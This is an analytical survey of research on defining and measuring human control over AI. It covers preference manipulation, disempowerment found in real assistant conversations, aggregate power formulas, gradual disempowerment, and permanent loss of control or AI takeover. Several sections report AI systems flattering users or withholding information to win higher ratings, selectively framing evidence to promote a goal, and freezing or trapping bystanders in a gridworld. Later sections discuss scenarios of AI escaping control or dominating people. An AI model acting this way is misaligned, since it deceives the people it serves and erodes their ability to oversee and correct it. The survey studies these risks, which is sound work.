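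Judging by later preferences rewards manipulation. If the final Bob is the judge, even one step of influence scores higher than doing nothing, because the changed Bob values it at 100, while an uninfluenced Bob values doing nothing at only 10. Carroll and colleagues see a similar incentive in the usual way of training language models on human feedback. People rate a reply after reading it, so a model can get a better rating by flattering them or hiding information. Scoring each moment by Bob's preferences at that moment only delays the problem, because the gains from influence make up for the initial loss by the third step.

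### What she would have wanted without the AI

A natural compromise is to let people's preferences change, but only as they would have changed without the AI. Carroll and colleagues define an AI as influencing someone's preferences if the probabilities of the different paths those preferences could take differ from what they would be if the AI always did nothing.

The definition must specify what it means for the machine to do nothing. Suppose the woman would choose room 3 if the machine stayed silent, room 2 if it listed what was in each room, and room 1 after its sales pitch. If silence is the baseline, both the list and the pitch change her goal. But silence also counts as changing her goal if the list is the baseline, because it leaves her wanting a room she would reject if she knew more. The baseline can also be a product of manipulation, as it would be if a rival machine would have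 talked her into room 4 in this one's absence. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the do-nothing baseline is hard to specify in practice, but find it useful for theory.

Comparing probabilities can also miss influence on individuals. Suppose half of all undecided visitors would come to want room 1 and half room 2. A machine could identify which room each visitor was leaning towards and persuade them to want the other. The overall split would still be half and half, so this would count as no influence under the definition, even though the machine had reversed everyone's goal. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) describes a related problem for AIs that learn their goals while acting. An AI can sometimes completely invert a learning process that meets a condition called unriggability. A stronger condition, uninfluenceability, prevents this but requires designers to specify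 a great deal in advance. For example, if the AI is supposed to learn by asking a parent, they must define "asking" and "parent".

Even if the baseline is good, an AI that may never shift someone's preferences away from it can't help them improve on it. Carroll and colleagues therefore propose a test that allows influence if the AI's policy scores at least as well as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. This avoids choosing between earlier and later selves, but it gives each of them a veto, so in Bob's case only doing nothing passes.

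### The same numbers with a different story

Carroll and colleagues tell a second story with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want to be nudged while she is tired, but once she has exercised, she wants the AI to nudge her every time, including when she is tired. Many people who would protect Bob from the conspiracy theories would want the AI to nudge Diana, though others would find that paternalistic.

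Any rule that uses only the rewards and the transition probabilities must treat the two cases alike. One objection is that the model leaves out relevant facts, such as whether the AI showed Bob falsehoods. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on an incomplete description, but doubt that anyone could include everything relevant for a system that deals with all of life. The objection is still a good one, because a definition of control would need information about how a preference changed, as well as what it was before and after. Carroll and colleagues are also cautiously optimistic, since people often help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

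### Endorsement on reflection

Perhaps a change in a person's preferences is acceptable if she endorses it when she thinks it over. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) turns this into a constraint on an AI's policy. It requires that the person's dissatisfaction with the whole course of events, judged by her preferences at the end, stay below a set level.

The AI can meet that requirement by changing the person until they endorse the change. Bob the conspiracy theorist looks back on his conversion with satisfaction. Kanwal and Tran also limit the conflict between someone's short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. That limit would catch an AI that left Bob torn between his new habits and his old principles, but not one that converted him thoroughly enough to change his principles too.

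We could instead ask what a person would want if she knew more and thought more clearly. This ideal person doesn't exist, so an AI can't manipulate her directly, but nobody can ask her what she wants either. Somebody has to estimate it, and if the AI makes the estimate, the AI is again choosing the goal.

A more practical option is to ask people beforehand which kinds of influence they accept. The woman might allow the machine to describe the rooms but not to flatter her. Carroll and colleagues suggest that future models include preferences about how one's preferences change, which their own model can express only indirectly. Asking her beforehand would give the woman some authority over how the machine influences her, although she would have to foresee the methods a capable machine might use. If she later asked for flattery, the designer would have to decide whether to honour her earlier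 request or her later one.

### Forbidding certain means

A ban on deception avoids many of these questions, because whether a statement is false doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. But the persuading machine could comply with the ban by describing room 1's view and leaving out its broken heating. *JANUS* (2026) tested language models for this kind of selectiveness. When the models had a goal, such as promoting a financial product, they tended to rearrange and reframe the available evidence to support it. A ban on false statements alone would not cover this. The effect was strongest in media, workplace and finance scenarios, and close to zero for most models in legal ones.

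A ban on all manipulation would cover it, but would need a definition of manipulation. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper on robots that adapt to their users, defines manipulation as exploiting people's thoughts or feelings to steer them in ways that mainly serve the system or its designers "rather than the user's reflective interests". Applying this definition requires knowing what those interests are, which is the question the ban was meant to avoid.

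Rules about means are still useful. A rule against lying would have protected Bob if the conspiracy theories were false, and would still have let Diana's trainer encourage her. Such rules work less well against influence that is honest, slight and constant.

### Following intent and still losing options

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that an AI can do what people intend and still reduce their control over their lives, because the world the AI acts on partly shapes what people intend. For an AI that tries to satisfy people, simplifying what they want may be easier than solving their harder problems.

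Mitelut and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated person who repeatedly chooses among four options with the same average reward. Random outside influences change how much the person values each option, but the person keeps using all four over 10,000 steps. They then add an AI that recommends whichever option the person values most, and each recommendation slightly raises that option's value. Although each increase is only 1/200 the size of the random influences, one option gradually crowds out the others.

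Small nudges can have such a large effect because they don't cancel out. If each outside influence were +1 or −1 at random, 10,000 of them would typically produce a net change of about 100. The AI's 10,000 nudges of 0.005 add up to 50 if they all favour the same option. The person also starts to choose that option more often.

An AI that knew only the person's starting values still narrowed the options in use, though less, so freezing the original preferences was again only a partial remedy. A hard limit on how far the AI could move any value kept all the options in use, but Mitelut and colleagues call this result trivial.

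The simulation supports a narrower claim than the paper's title. Mitelut and colleagues build the nudge into the model, so the AI doesn't discover for itself that narrowing people's wishes is a good strategy. The person also ends up with more reward than she would without the AI. She has lost something only if options matter beyond the satisfaction they bring, as people who value control for its own sake would say they do.

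To protect people's options, Mitelut and colleagues want AIs to maximise a separate agency term as well as people's approval. This term sums the values f(g) of the goals open to a person, where f reflects how much a goal contributes to her well-being and how able she is to achieve it. If an action lowers a goal's value, the formula multiplies the remaining value by a penalty factor ζ, so gains elsewhere can't easily make up for the loss.

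As written, the formula fails when a goal is lost completely. Suppose two goals are each worth 5, and an action raises one to 12 and reduces the other to 0. With ζ = 0.5, the new total is 12 + 0.5 × 0 = 12, which beats the original 10 because the penalty multiplies zero and has no effect. Subtracting a penalty proportional to the loss would fix this. For instance, if the formula subtracted half a point for each point lost, the total would be 12 − 0.5 × 5 = 9.5, and the AI would leave both goals alone.

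A harder problem is who decides which goals contribute to well-being. Mitelut and colleagues think AI systems must increasingly decide this, because people won't be able to predict the effects of advanced systems' actions. But an AI that judges which of a person's goals are worth protecting has some power to set those goals. They suggest starting from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which at least takes part of the choice away from the AI.

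They also answer the objection that AI can't override basic needs such as food and sleep. They reply that people could keep those needs, and even keep feeling in control, while losing most of their actual influence. They respond to the suggestion that giving up agency for safety is a normal part of social life by asking who would have the right to make that decision for everyone, and whether handing nearly all agency to AI could ever be safe.

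### Evidence from real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of such effects in conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. The definition concerns outcomes rather than abilities, so someone who asks an AI to write a public comment that misstates her views is disempowered in this sense, even though she could have written an accurate one herself.

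Transcripts rarely reveal a person's values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured disempowerment potential, such as when the AI confirmed a delusion, passed moral judgment on someone's partner, or wrote messages that the user seemed ready to send unchanged. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a loose standard on a four-level scale because a "severe" rating counts as close enough to a "moderate" one.

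Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgments and for distorted actions was rarer, but each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. If a service had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would have severe potential for distorted beliefs. When Sharma and colleagues included moderate cases, they found potential for at least one of the three kinds of distortion in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1% of those about software development.

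They also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message the AI had written. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%, but no confirmed cases of distorted value judgments. This is only weak evidence that distorted value judgments are rare, because the method relied on users recognising the problem and saying so in the same conversation, which a user completely persuaded by the AI would not do. Most of the users who had adopted distorted beliefs went on believing them, and few expressed regret.

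User approval was no better as a warning sign. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of positive ratings than average. Approval was below average when users had acted against their values but above average when they had adopted false beliefs. People who judge influence by the beliefs it has given them would rate conversations this way, though Sharma and colleagues note that the ratings could also reflect a genuine wish to defer. Disempowerment potential also became more common in this sample between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether the models, the users or the kinds of people who leave ratings had changed.

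A single transcript also doesn't show what someone valued before the conversation, what she did afterward, or what she would have believed or done without the AI. It can't show how small shifts add up over a year. The study counted harmful patterns but didn't measure how often conversations left people better informed or more able to act on their values, so it can't confirm Anthropic's claim that the AI's influence in personal matters is helpful in the vast majority of cases.

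### What a mathematical version would need

Sharma and colleagues' definition identifies what is wrong with the persuading machine if room 1 isn't what the woman truly values. A formal version would have to replace "truly" with a variable and a rule for finding its value. Sharma and colleagues describe values as deep principles that each person must discover for herself. This distinguishes values from passing wishes, but it doesn't settle whether a principle she adopted after months of talking to an AI is authentically hers.

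A formal version would need a way to compare different kinds of loss. Ratings from "none" to "severe" don't show whether one severely distorted belief is worse than two moderately distorted actions. It would also need a measure of what a person can bring about. A woman who knows that the blocked machine opens only room 1, and who wishes it would open room 3, has accurate beliefs and authentic values. If she makes the best of room 1, her actions fit those values, so she counts as empowered. Sharma and colleagues intend this, since they hold that even a prisoner can be empowered within her situation. Their definition can therefore only supplement a measure of control over the environment.

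Randomised trials, which they recommend for future work, would supply the missing baseline by comparing people who use an AI with similar people who don't. But a comparison between groups could still miss an AI that reversed each user's preference and left the averages unchanged. To detect that, researchers would also have to record what each person wanted before first using the AI.

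## From one person to humanity

Two people who share one panel of buttons and want different rooms can't both decide which door opens. Humanity has the same difficulty, so "humans keep control" could mean at least three things. It could mean that each person controls her own part of the environment, that some group can get what it wants by acting together, or that the outcome follows everyone's wishes, combined by a fair rule, whether or not anyone acts.

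### Three neighbours and a front door

Ana, Bea and Cleo each have their own panel of four doors, run by an obedient machine. They also share a front door, which locks automatically for a month unless at least two of them attend a residents' meeting. All three want the front door open, but attending takes an evening.

None of them can guarantee alone that the front door is open, because the other two might stay at home. Any two can guarantee it by going together. In the notation of coalition logic, [{Ana}]open is false and [{Ana, Bea}]open is true.

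Suppose each of them expects the other two to stay at home. She would then waste an evening by going, and the door would stay locked, so all three stay at home and get a result that they all reject. A person's individual power is the logarithm of the effective number of goals she can attain. Each of them still has 2 bits because she can enter any of her four rooms. If an open front door counted as a fifth goal and the door always stayed open, she would have log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. Locking it therefore reduces each person's individual power by only 0.32 bits.

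Coalition logic implies that the three neighbours together control the front door, but it assumes a joint plan that they never made. As an alternative to their main approach, Heitzig and Potham suggest measuring a group's capability to attain collective goals. If the measure uses a model of how the group would really behave, the neighbours' capability to keep the door open is 0 until they learn to coordinate.

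A machine that read their minds and kept the door open would satisfy the third meaning even if the neighbours never met. But people's wishes don't always combine into one answer. Suppose the neighbours must turn a shared hall into a gym, a library or a café. Ana ranks them in that order, Bea prefers the library, then the café, then the gym, and Cleo prefers the café, then the gym, then the library. Two of the three prefer the gym to the library, two prefer the library to the café, and two prefer the café to the gym. If they vote on one pair and then put the winner against the remaining option, whoever picks the first pair decides the result. An AI that ran the vote could do this without voting itself.

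### A formula for everyone's power

Heitzig and Potham combine people's individual powers W₁, W₂, … into one number, the aggregate power

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ·W),

where the sum runs over all the people and ξ, which is above 0, sets how strongly the formula penalises inequality. With ξ = 1, each person's term is simply 1 divided by her effective number of goals. Here are three ways for two people to share 4 bits:

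| Individual powers (bits) | Effective numbers of goals | Sum of the terms | Aggregate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 4 and 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 and 1 | 8 and 2 | 0.625 | 0.68 |
| 4 and 0 | 16 and 1 | 1.0625 | −0.09 |

The formula follows from a set of axioms, three of which carry most of the moral weight:

- Anonymity: it matters how many people have each level of power, but not who they are.
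- Inequality aversion: moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raises the total, as long as they don't swap places.
- Limited trade-off: if two people are equally powerful, there is some loss to one that no gain to the other can make up for.

Other axioms require that the total depend only on individual powers and rise whenever anyone's power rises. A person who is equally powerful in two situations must not affect which situation ranks higher, and adding an all-powerful person must not change the total. Together with anonymity, these axioms imply that the total is some function of a sum with one term per person.

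Heitzig and Potham also require that delaying everyone's goals equally never changes the ranking of two situations. Such a delay subtracts the same number of bits from everyone's power, and only three kinds of term keep the ranking fixed when that happens: those that rise linearly with power, those that rise ever faster, and those that level off. The limited trade-off axiom rules out the first two, because they would let a large enough gain to one person outweigh any loss to another. Inequality aversion also rules them out, so either axiom is enough. The logarithm comes from requiring that one person's power in unrelated parts of life adds up.

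### What inequality aversion costs

With ξ = 1, two people with 1 bit each have an aggregate power of 0, which is higher than the −0.09 they would have if one had 4 bits and the other had 0. An AI guided by the formula would therefore reduce one person from 16 goals to 2 to raise another from 1 goal to 2. Anyone who thinks people may keep advantages they have earned could object, since anonymity means that how people came by their power makes no difference. But taking power from someone when nobody else gains never raises the aggregate.

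Others may find the protection too weak. Suppose everyone starts with 1 bit and ξ = 1. No gain to one other person can justify taking someone's last bit, but large enough gains to two others can. If two people go from 1 bit to 3 while a third falls from 1 to 0, the sum drops from 1.5 to 1.25, so aggregate power rises. Heitzig and Potham prove that no gains to k other people who start with 1 bit each can justify taking someone's last bit if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. Extending this protection to gains by 8 billion others requires a ξ of about 33. At that setting, giving an eighth of a bit to one person who has 0 bits would outweigh any gains to 8 billion people who have 1 bit each.

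Heitzig and Potham accept that some of these axioms may seem extreme, but defend them by appealing to minimal individual rights, which protect a few basic choices no matter how much others would gain by overriding them. This is a good reason to protect someone's last bit, but a weaker reason to use the axioms to rank every distribution above that level.

The formula also gives strange results when the number of people changes. If n people have 2 bits of power each, aggregate power with ξ = 1 is 2 − log₂ n, so it falls from 1 to 0.42 when a third person joins two others. An AI that maximised it would have a reason to discourage births. It would also have a reason to let people die if the dead drop out of the sum, but not if they stay in it with no power. Heitzig and Potham expect such problems of population ethics, as well as disputes over who counts as human. They do not study people's power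 over one another, which often makes inequality dangerous.

### Helping one person at another's expense

Most AI assistants serve one user, in places that the user shares with other people. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated this on a 5-by-5 grid with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each tried to reach a target square, and got a new target after each success. The assistant's training rewarded it only for helping the user.

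The researchers estimated how much information the bystander's actions gave about her position three steps later. This is a variant of empowerment that assumes a fixed pattern of actions instead of searching for the one that maximizes this information. They counted the bystander as disempowered if this estimate, totalled over an episode, was lower with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random.

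The researchers generated 400 random layouts, 100 for each of four sets of abilities. They trained some assistants to maximise the user's empowerment and others to infer her goal and help her reach it. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
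| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

More capable assistants did not always do more harm. The objective made no significant difference for the two weaker assistants but a large difference for the two stronger ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze her to stop it. The other assistant assumed the bystander would move at random when it calculated the user's empowerment, so it had less reason to stop her.

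In the layouts with the worst losses, the assistants disempowered the bystander in several ways. One that could only push boxes shoved them towards her target, then stood on the target for the rest of the episode. Another arranged boxes to form a narrow gap and stood in it. A third left her boxed into a corner because the user's target never appeared there.

This last case shows that the result depends on what the assistant is compared with. An assistant that moves boxes at random will sometimes free the bystander by accident, but with no assistant she would still be stuck. The percentages also measure only how often she lost empowerment, not how much. And because the layouts placed the user where boxes could trap her, the percentages can't be used to estimate how often real assistants harm bystanders. They do show that an assistant helping one person can take control from another without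 aiming to.

Yang and colleagues then rewarded the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer targets. The sum is also the same whether one person has 4 bits and the other has 0 or each has 2, so the assistant could still disempower a bystander if the user gained enough. Heitzig and Potham's formula would rank the equal split higher.

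### Economy, culture and state

Whole societies could end up like the bystander if the systems around them stopped needing people. Kulveit et al. (2025) argue in *Position* that this could happen gradually, without a sudden jump in AI capabilities or an AI that sets out to seize power. Companies now need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people repeat them. This dependence gives people influence even where they have no formal say. If AI systems did the work, funded the state and produced most of the culture, organisations would lose a reason to serve people, while competition would still push them to hand over more to AI.

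Kulveit et al. expect the three systems to reinforce one another. Those with economic power can shape culture and political decisions, and cultural change affects how people vote and spend. They argue that this could lead to an effectively irreversible loss of human influence.

Oil states offer a partial precedent for the political step. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI, argues that governments funded by oil have little incentive to look after their citizens, and that the same would be true of governments funded by taxes on AI. The paper overstates its case when it claims that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. But the comparison still holds, because a government can be generous to citizens who have no way to influence it. Norway fits the argument less well, since it became rich from oil and stayed democratic. It was already a democracy when it found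 the oil, which suggests that the order of events matters.

The process could begin before AI replaces anyone. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete first with teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams outperform people working alone, but the assistants distort the values that go into the teams' work, economically and culturally important work could drift away from human values.

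### Would people let it happen?

The simplest objection is that people could live on capital instead of wages. They could own shares in AI companies, have AI advisers invest for them, and vote to tax the rest. But many people own little capital, and property is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Someone whose labour is worthless also cannot earn back lost savings, as a worker can.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that would slow it down, such as people noticing what is happening to them and organising. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers have gone on strike for rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that today's displaced workers are often highly skilled, which may help them organise, and that the United States, the European Union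 and China are unlikely to follow the same path.

This objection is strong against any claim that disempowerment would be smooth or uniform, but weaker against the claim that people would lose in the end. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and AI would remove that dependence. Jedlička also concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed early, while people still have something to withhold.

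*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online response to the argument, questions whether handing over decisions is bad at all. It argues that aligned AI could be wiser and less selfish than people, and could even increase people's effective control. It also suggests that people could deal with problems as they emerge. Its rough guess is that gradual disempowerment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

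Much of this disagreement depends on whom the AI systems would obey. If each one faithfully serves a particular person, it is hard to see how everyone could lose control, because somebody would be giving the orders. But an AI might instead serve a ministry or a corporation, and the person nominally in charge might only approve what it proposes. The British king is in a similar position, since the government collects taxes in his name but he has no say in how it spends them. However, one English king was executed and another deposed as the monarchy lost its power, so this history supports Jedlička's expectation of conflict as much as it supports a gradual decline.

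### What a formal version would track

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts "effective human agency" on a scale from 0 to 1. The term means people's practical ability, through suitable institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. This agency could fall to 0 even while people still held formal authority. The scale is only shorthand, and the paper gives no rule for calculating where a society stands on it.

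Responsiveness, the difference that people's wishes make to the outcome, could fill the gap. Suppose a type of law passes 70% of the time when most people favour it and 20% of the time when most oppose it. Responsiveness is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. If the figures later become 45% and 40%, responsiveness falls to 0.05. The comparison has to hold everyone else's wishes fixed, because a majority that happens to agree with the owners of AI companies would otherwise seem influential. It also has to allow for manipulation, since a government might perfectly follow public opinion that AI systems had shaped.

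Responsiveness doesn't measure dependence, which is central to Kulveit et al.'s argument. To measure dependence, we need the group version of guaranteed value, which is what people could secure together if companies and the state stopped cooperating. If human workers produce 90% of output, a general strike can stop 90% of it, but if AI produces 90%, the same strike stops only about 10%. A government might still grant everything people ask for, which would keep responsiveness at 0.5, but people would have far less leverage if it stopped.

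Tracking both leverage and responsiveness would make the dispute easier to settle. Kulveit et al.'s argument implies that responsiveness will tend to fall after leverage does. Their critics can reply that good institutions or faithful AI would keep responsiveness high. Individual power would be a poor substitute for either quantity because, as in the front door example, each person's score might hardly change while the group lost something everyone wanted.

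### When a few people keep control

Suppose ten people own every advanced AI system in a society of 1,000. The systems obey their owners, accept correction and shut down on request. The other 990 people have no useful work to withhold and no say in what the systems do. Humans have complete control of the AI, and the ten owners acting together can bring about almost anything they agree on. "Humans keep control" is true here if it means that some group of humans has control, but false if it means that each person does or that the outcome follows a fair combination of everyone's wishes.

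Adding up everyone's power can rank this society above an equal one. If each owner decides 300 separate yes-or-no questions and everyone else decides nothing, the total is 3,000 bits, compared with 2,000 if all 1,000 people had 2 bits each. Heitzig and Potham's formula reverses the ranking. With ξ = 1, aggregate power is about −9.95 in the first society and −7.97 in the second. Giving the owners still more power would barely change the first figure.

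*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how a society could get there. Economic power concentrates among the owners of AI, who turn it into political power, and everyone else's interests count for less and less in decisions about resources and technology. More obedient AI would not prevent this and could make it easier, because an owner with reliable machines no longer needs the cooperation of soldiers, officials or employees who might refuse an order.

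## Keeping control over time, and its link to existential catastrophe

If ten people own every AI system in a society, a measure of control at a single moment gives them the same score whether they keep that position for a year or forever. Claims that people will maintain or improve their control are about a period of time. An exact claim of this kind needs a measure of control, a baseline score for comparison, a threshold for how far the score may fall, and a horizon, which is the date up to which the claim applies.

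### Maintaining and improving

Let M(t) be people's score at time t, B(t) the baseline and θ the fraction of the baseline they want to keep. They maintain control up to the horizon T if

M(t) ≥ θ · B(t) for every t from 0 to T.

They improve it if M(T) is greater than B(T). Since nobody knows the future, a practical version would also include a minimum probability that this holds, such as 95%.

Suppose a woman with a progressive illness can attain eight goals today. In ten years she will be able to attain six with an AI carer and four without any AI. With the best help doctors and engineers could give her, she would be able to attain sixteen.

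| Baseline | Goals she could attain | Verdict on six goals with the carer |
|---|---|---|
| Her situation today | 8 | Her control has fallen by a quarter |
| The same year without AI | 4 | Her control has risen by half |
| The best attainable | 16 | She has less than half of what she could have |

Two people who agree on all these numbers could therefore disagree about whether her control has improved.

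If we compare her with how she is today, we attribute the effects of her illness to the carer. Comparing her with a world without AI avoids this, but we can never observe that world, and the result depends on when the AI is removed from it. If she has relied on the carer for ten years and forgotten how to manage alone, switching it off might leave her able to achieve two goals instead of four. An AI that made people dependent would look better when compared with the lower figure. Under the best attainable baseline, almost everyone has already lost control, but it is the only one of the three that counts missed opportunities.

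Measuring control only against the previous year's level can hide a large loss. If people accept any year in which their control falls by no more than 2%, they could have as little as 36% of their original control after fifty years without breaking the rule.

The threshold also depends on whether control is measured in goals or in bits, the base-2 logarithm of the number of goals. Ninety percent of eight goals is 7.2 goals. Eight goals are 3 bits, and 90% of that is 2.7 bits, or about 6.5 goals. Someone who goes from eight goals to seven has therefore kept at least 90% of her control in bits but not in goals.

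### A definition of permanent loss

By the formula above, a patient under anaesthetic fails to maintain control, even though she regains all of it two hours later. Existential risk concerns losses from which people can't recover. We can define such losses by combining a control measure with the engineering concept of whether a state can be reached.

Let K be the set of states in which people's score is at or above the threshold. A state s outside K is a permanent loss of control if

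max over π of P(people ever return to K | s, π) = 0,

where π can be any policy available to people. In words, nothing they could do would ever bring control back above the threshold. The viability kernel contains the states from which a controller can stay within limits, whereas these are the states from which people can't get back inside them.

We can find the permanent losses by starting with K and repeatedly adding every state from which some available policy has a chance of leading into the set, until no more states qualify. The remaining states are the permanent losses. People who enter one can only move to other permanent losses, because a way back to K from any later state would also have been a way back from the earlier one.

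This definition is only an illustration, and its requirement of exactly zero probability is too strict. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) imagines a global dictatorship with about a 1% chance of being overthrown, and thinks it should still count as an existential catastrophe. She adds that hardly anything is strictly impossible, since even an extinct humanity could in principle reappear through a quantum fluctuation. We could replace the zero with a small number, such as 5%, but then a few losses classed as permanent would end. Greaves suggests describing such an escape as a catastrophe followed by an existential eucatastrophe, an event about as good as an existential catastrophe is bad.

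Assuming that people will follow the best available policy causes a different problem. Suppose a regime uses AI to hold on to power. If people resist, each year there is a 10% chance that they overthrow it and a 5% chance that it entrenches itself for good. Resistance eventually succeeds with probability 10/(10 + 5), or two thirds. If people are too frightened or divided to resist, the probability is zero, yet the definition doesn't count their loss of control as permanent because they could have resisted.

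Greaves raises a similar objection to defining humanity's potential by the best policy it could follow. Many of the scenarios that worry people are bad because nobody expects humanity to follow that policy. Counting only policies on which people could realistically coordinate would make the definition depend heavily on what "realistically" means. It seems better to report the chance of recovery both under the best policy and under the one people will probably follow. If only the second chance is low, a better policy could still lead to recovery, but people need help to follow it.

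The formula also has to use the true chances, which may differ from what people believe. In another of Greaves's examples, AI has made a dictatorship permanent, but only its inner circle knows. Everyone else reasonably hopes to overthrow it. Greaves thinks the catastrophe happens when the dictatorship takes over, even though most people only learn about it later. People could therefore suffer a permanent loss without noticing.

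Those chances also depend on how the AI behaves. If we assume it does the worst it could, as we do for guaranteed value, people may count as having permanently lost control even though the AI would in fact give it back.

A published definition in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* has the same two parts as the formula. It holds that humanity is permanently disempowered when it has lost both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic way to restore that influence, even if people survive and prosper. The paper also describes a "capability–control gap",

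G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t),

between what AI systems can do and society's capacity to monitor, restrain and interrupt them. The Sienickis, who wrote it, acknowledge that neither quantity has an agreed measure. A widening gap doesn't prove that control is inadequate, since the safeguards may still have a margin, and a gap that stays the same may already be dangerous.

### How the horizon changes the answer

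If each year brings a 1% chance of irreversible loss of control, the chance that people still have control after a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. After a thousand years, it is about 1 in 23,000. To have a 90% chance of keeping control for a century, people would need to cut the yearly risk to about 0.1%.

If the yearly risk of losing control stays constant at any level above zero, people will eventually lose control, but they might keep it forever if the risk falls fast enough. If the risk is 1% in the first year and then shrinks by 5% a year, the chance of never losing control is about 82%. A risk of 1/(100 + n) in year n also starts near 1% and approaches zero, but it falls too slowly. The chance of still having control after N years is then 100/(100 + N), which is 50% after a century and 10% after 900 years, and keeps falling towards zero.

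The 37% figure also assumes that we know the yearly risk. Suppose we put it at 1% because we think it is equally likely to be 0% every year or 2% every year. The chance of keeping control for a century is then the average of 100% and 13%, or about 57%.

Losing control has a different long-run effect when people can regain it than when the loss is permanent. If people have a 1% chance of losing control each year, and a 10% chance each year of regaining it once lost, they have a 63% chance of losing it at least once in a century. But in the long run they have control about 91% of the time. If an arrangement halved the risk of loss but made every loss permanent, they would have only a 61% chance of having control after a century, and less after that. A plan to prevent losses can therefore do harm if it weakens people's ability to recover from them.

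### Definitions of loss of control

Published definitions differ on whether a loss of control has to be hard to reverse. The European Union's code of practice refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and doesn't mention recovery. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define loss of control as scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires that there be no clear path to regaining control, and includes cases in which people passively give it up.

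All three concern control of AI systems. Under Bengio and colleagues' standard, if ten people own perfectly obedient systems, they have prevented a loss of control, whatever happens to everyone else, because someone still controls the systems.

Stix and colleagues instead grade events by severity (how many people they affect and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). They placed twelve scenarios from the literature on these two scales, using economic impact as a proxy for both. A "deviation" causes damage below the threshold the US government uses for national-level events. A "bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. A "strict" loss is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

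This scheme helps officials decide which incidents are urgent, but it mostly measures harm. If an AI quietly took over every government and ran them well, it might cause so little economic damage that the scheme would barely count the takeover as urgent. Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of their taxonomy because its nature is uncertain.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) surveys how writers use the term "loss of control". They more often treat it as a hazardous state that may lead to harm than as a harm in itself. They also disagree about whether an AI has to actively undermine control or people can just stop exercising it, and about whether the loss happens in a moment or over years. Both disagreements are about how people lose control, so a definition based on the state they end up in can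 cover all these cases.

Barrett and colleagues base their own approach on a method from safety engineering in which a controller keeps a system within bounds called safety constraints. The controller loses control when the system leaves those bounds. This can happen even if every AI works as its developers trained it to, because the fault may lie in how the system's parts interact.

### Takeover, prepotence and catastrophe

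Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, asks what people would lose if AI systems seized power. He takes his definition of power from Joseph Carlsmith, who describes it roughly as whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives. Bales then distinguishes three ways in which an AI's gain in power could disempower people:

- **Domination:** AI systems have illegitimate power over people, meaning that they can get people to do things they otherwise wouldn't. A good basketball coach has power over the team but doesn't dominate it, because the players consent and benefit.
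- **Incapacitation:** people lose the capacity to build good lives, with food, shelter and friendships.
- **Disenfranchisement:** humans lose their influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Even a human dictator would no longer have any.

People could live comfortably and still have no say in where civilisation is going, so disenfranchisement doesn't imply incapacitation. A powerful AI also wouldn't necessarily have reason to rule people. Bales argues that it would have most reason to do so in a "Goldilocks zone", where it is strong enough to control them but still weak enough to need their labour or be threatened by their resistance. Even then, trade might serve it better than force. He thinks disenfranchisement is more plausible if AI systems have goals that extend far into the future and need vast resources. But an AI with no interest in controlling people could ruin their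 lives by using up resources they need.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) defines a prepotent AI as one whose deployment would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, in a way that no group of living humans could stop or reverse, even if they all agreed to try. People might still be able to steer the change, so prepotence doesn't mean they have lost all influence.

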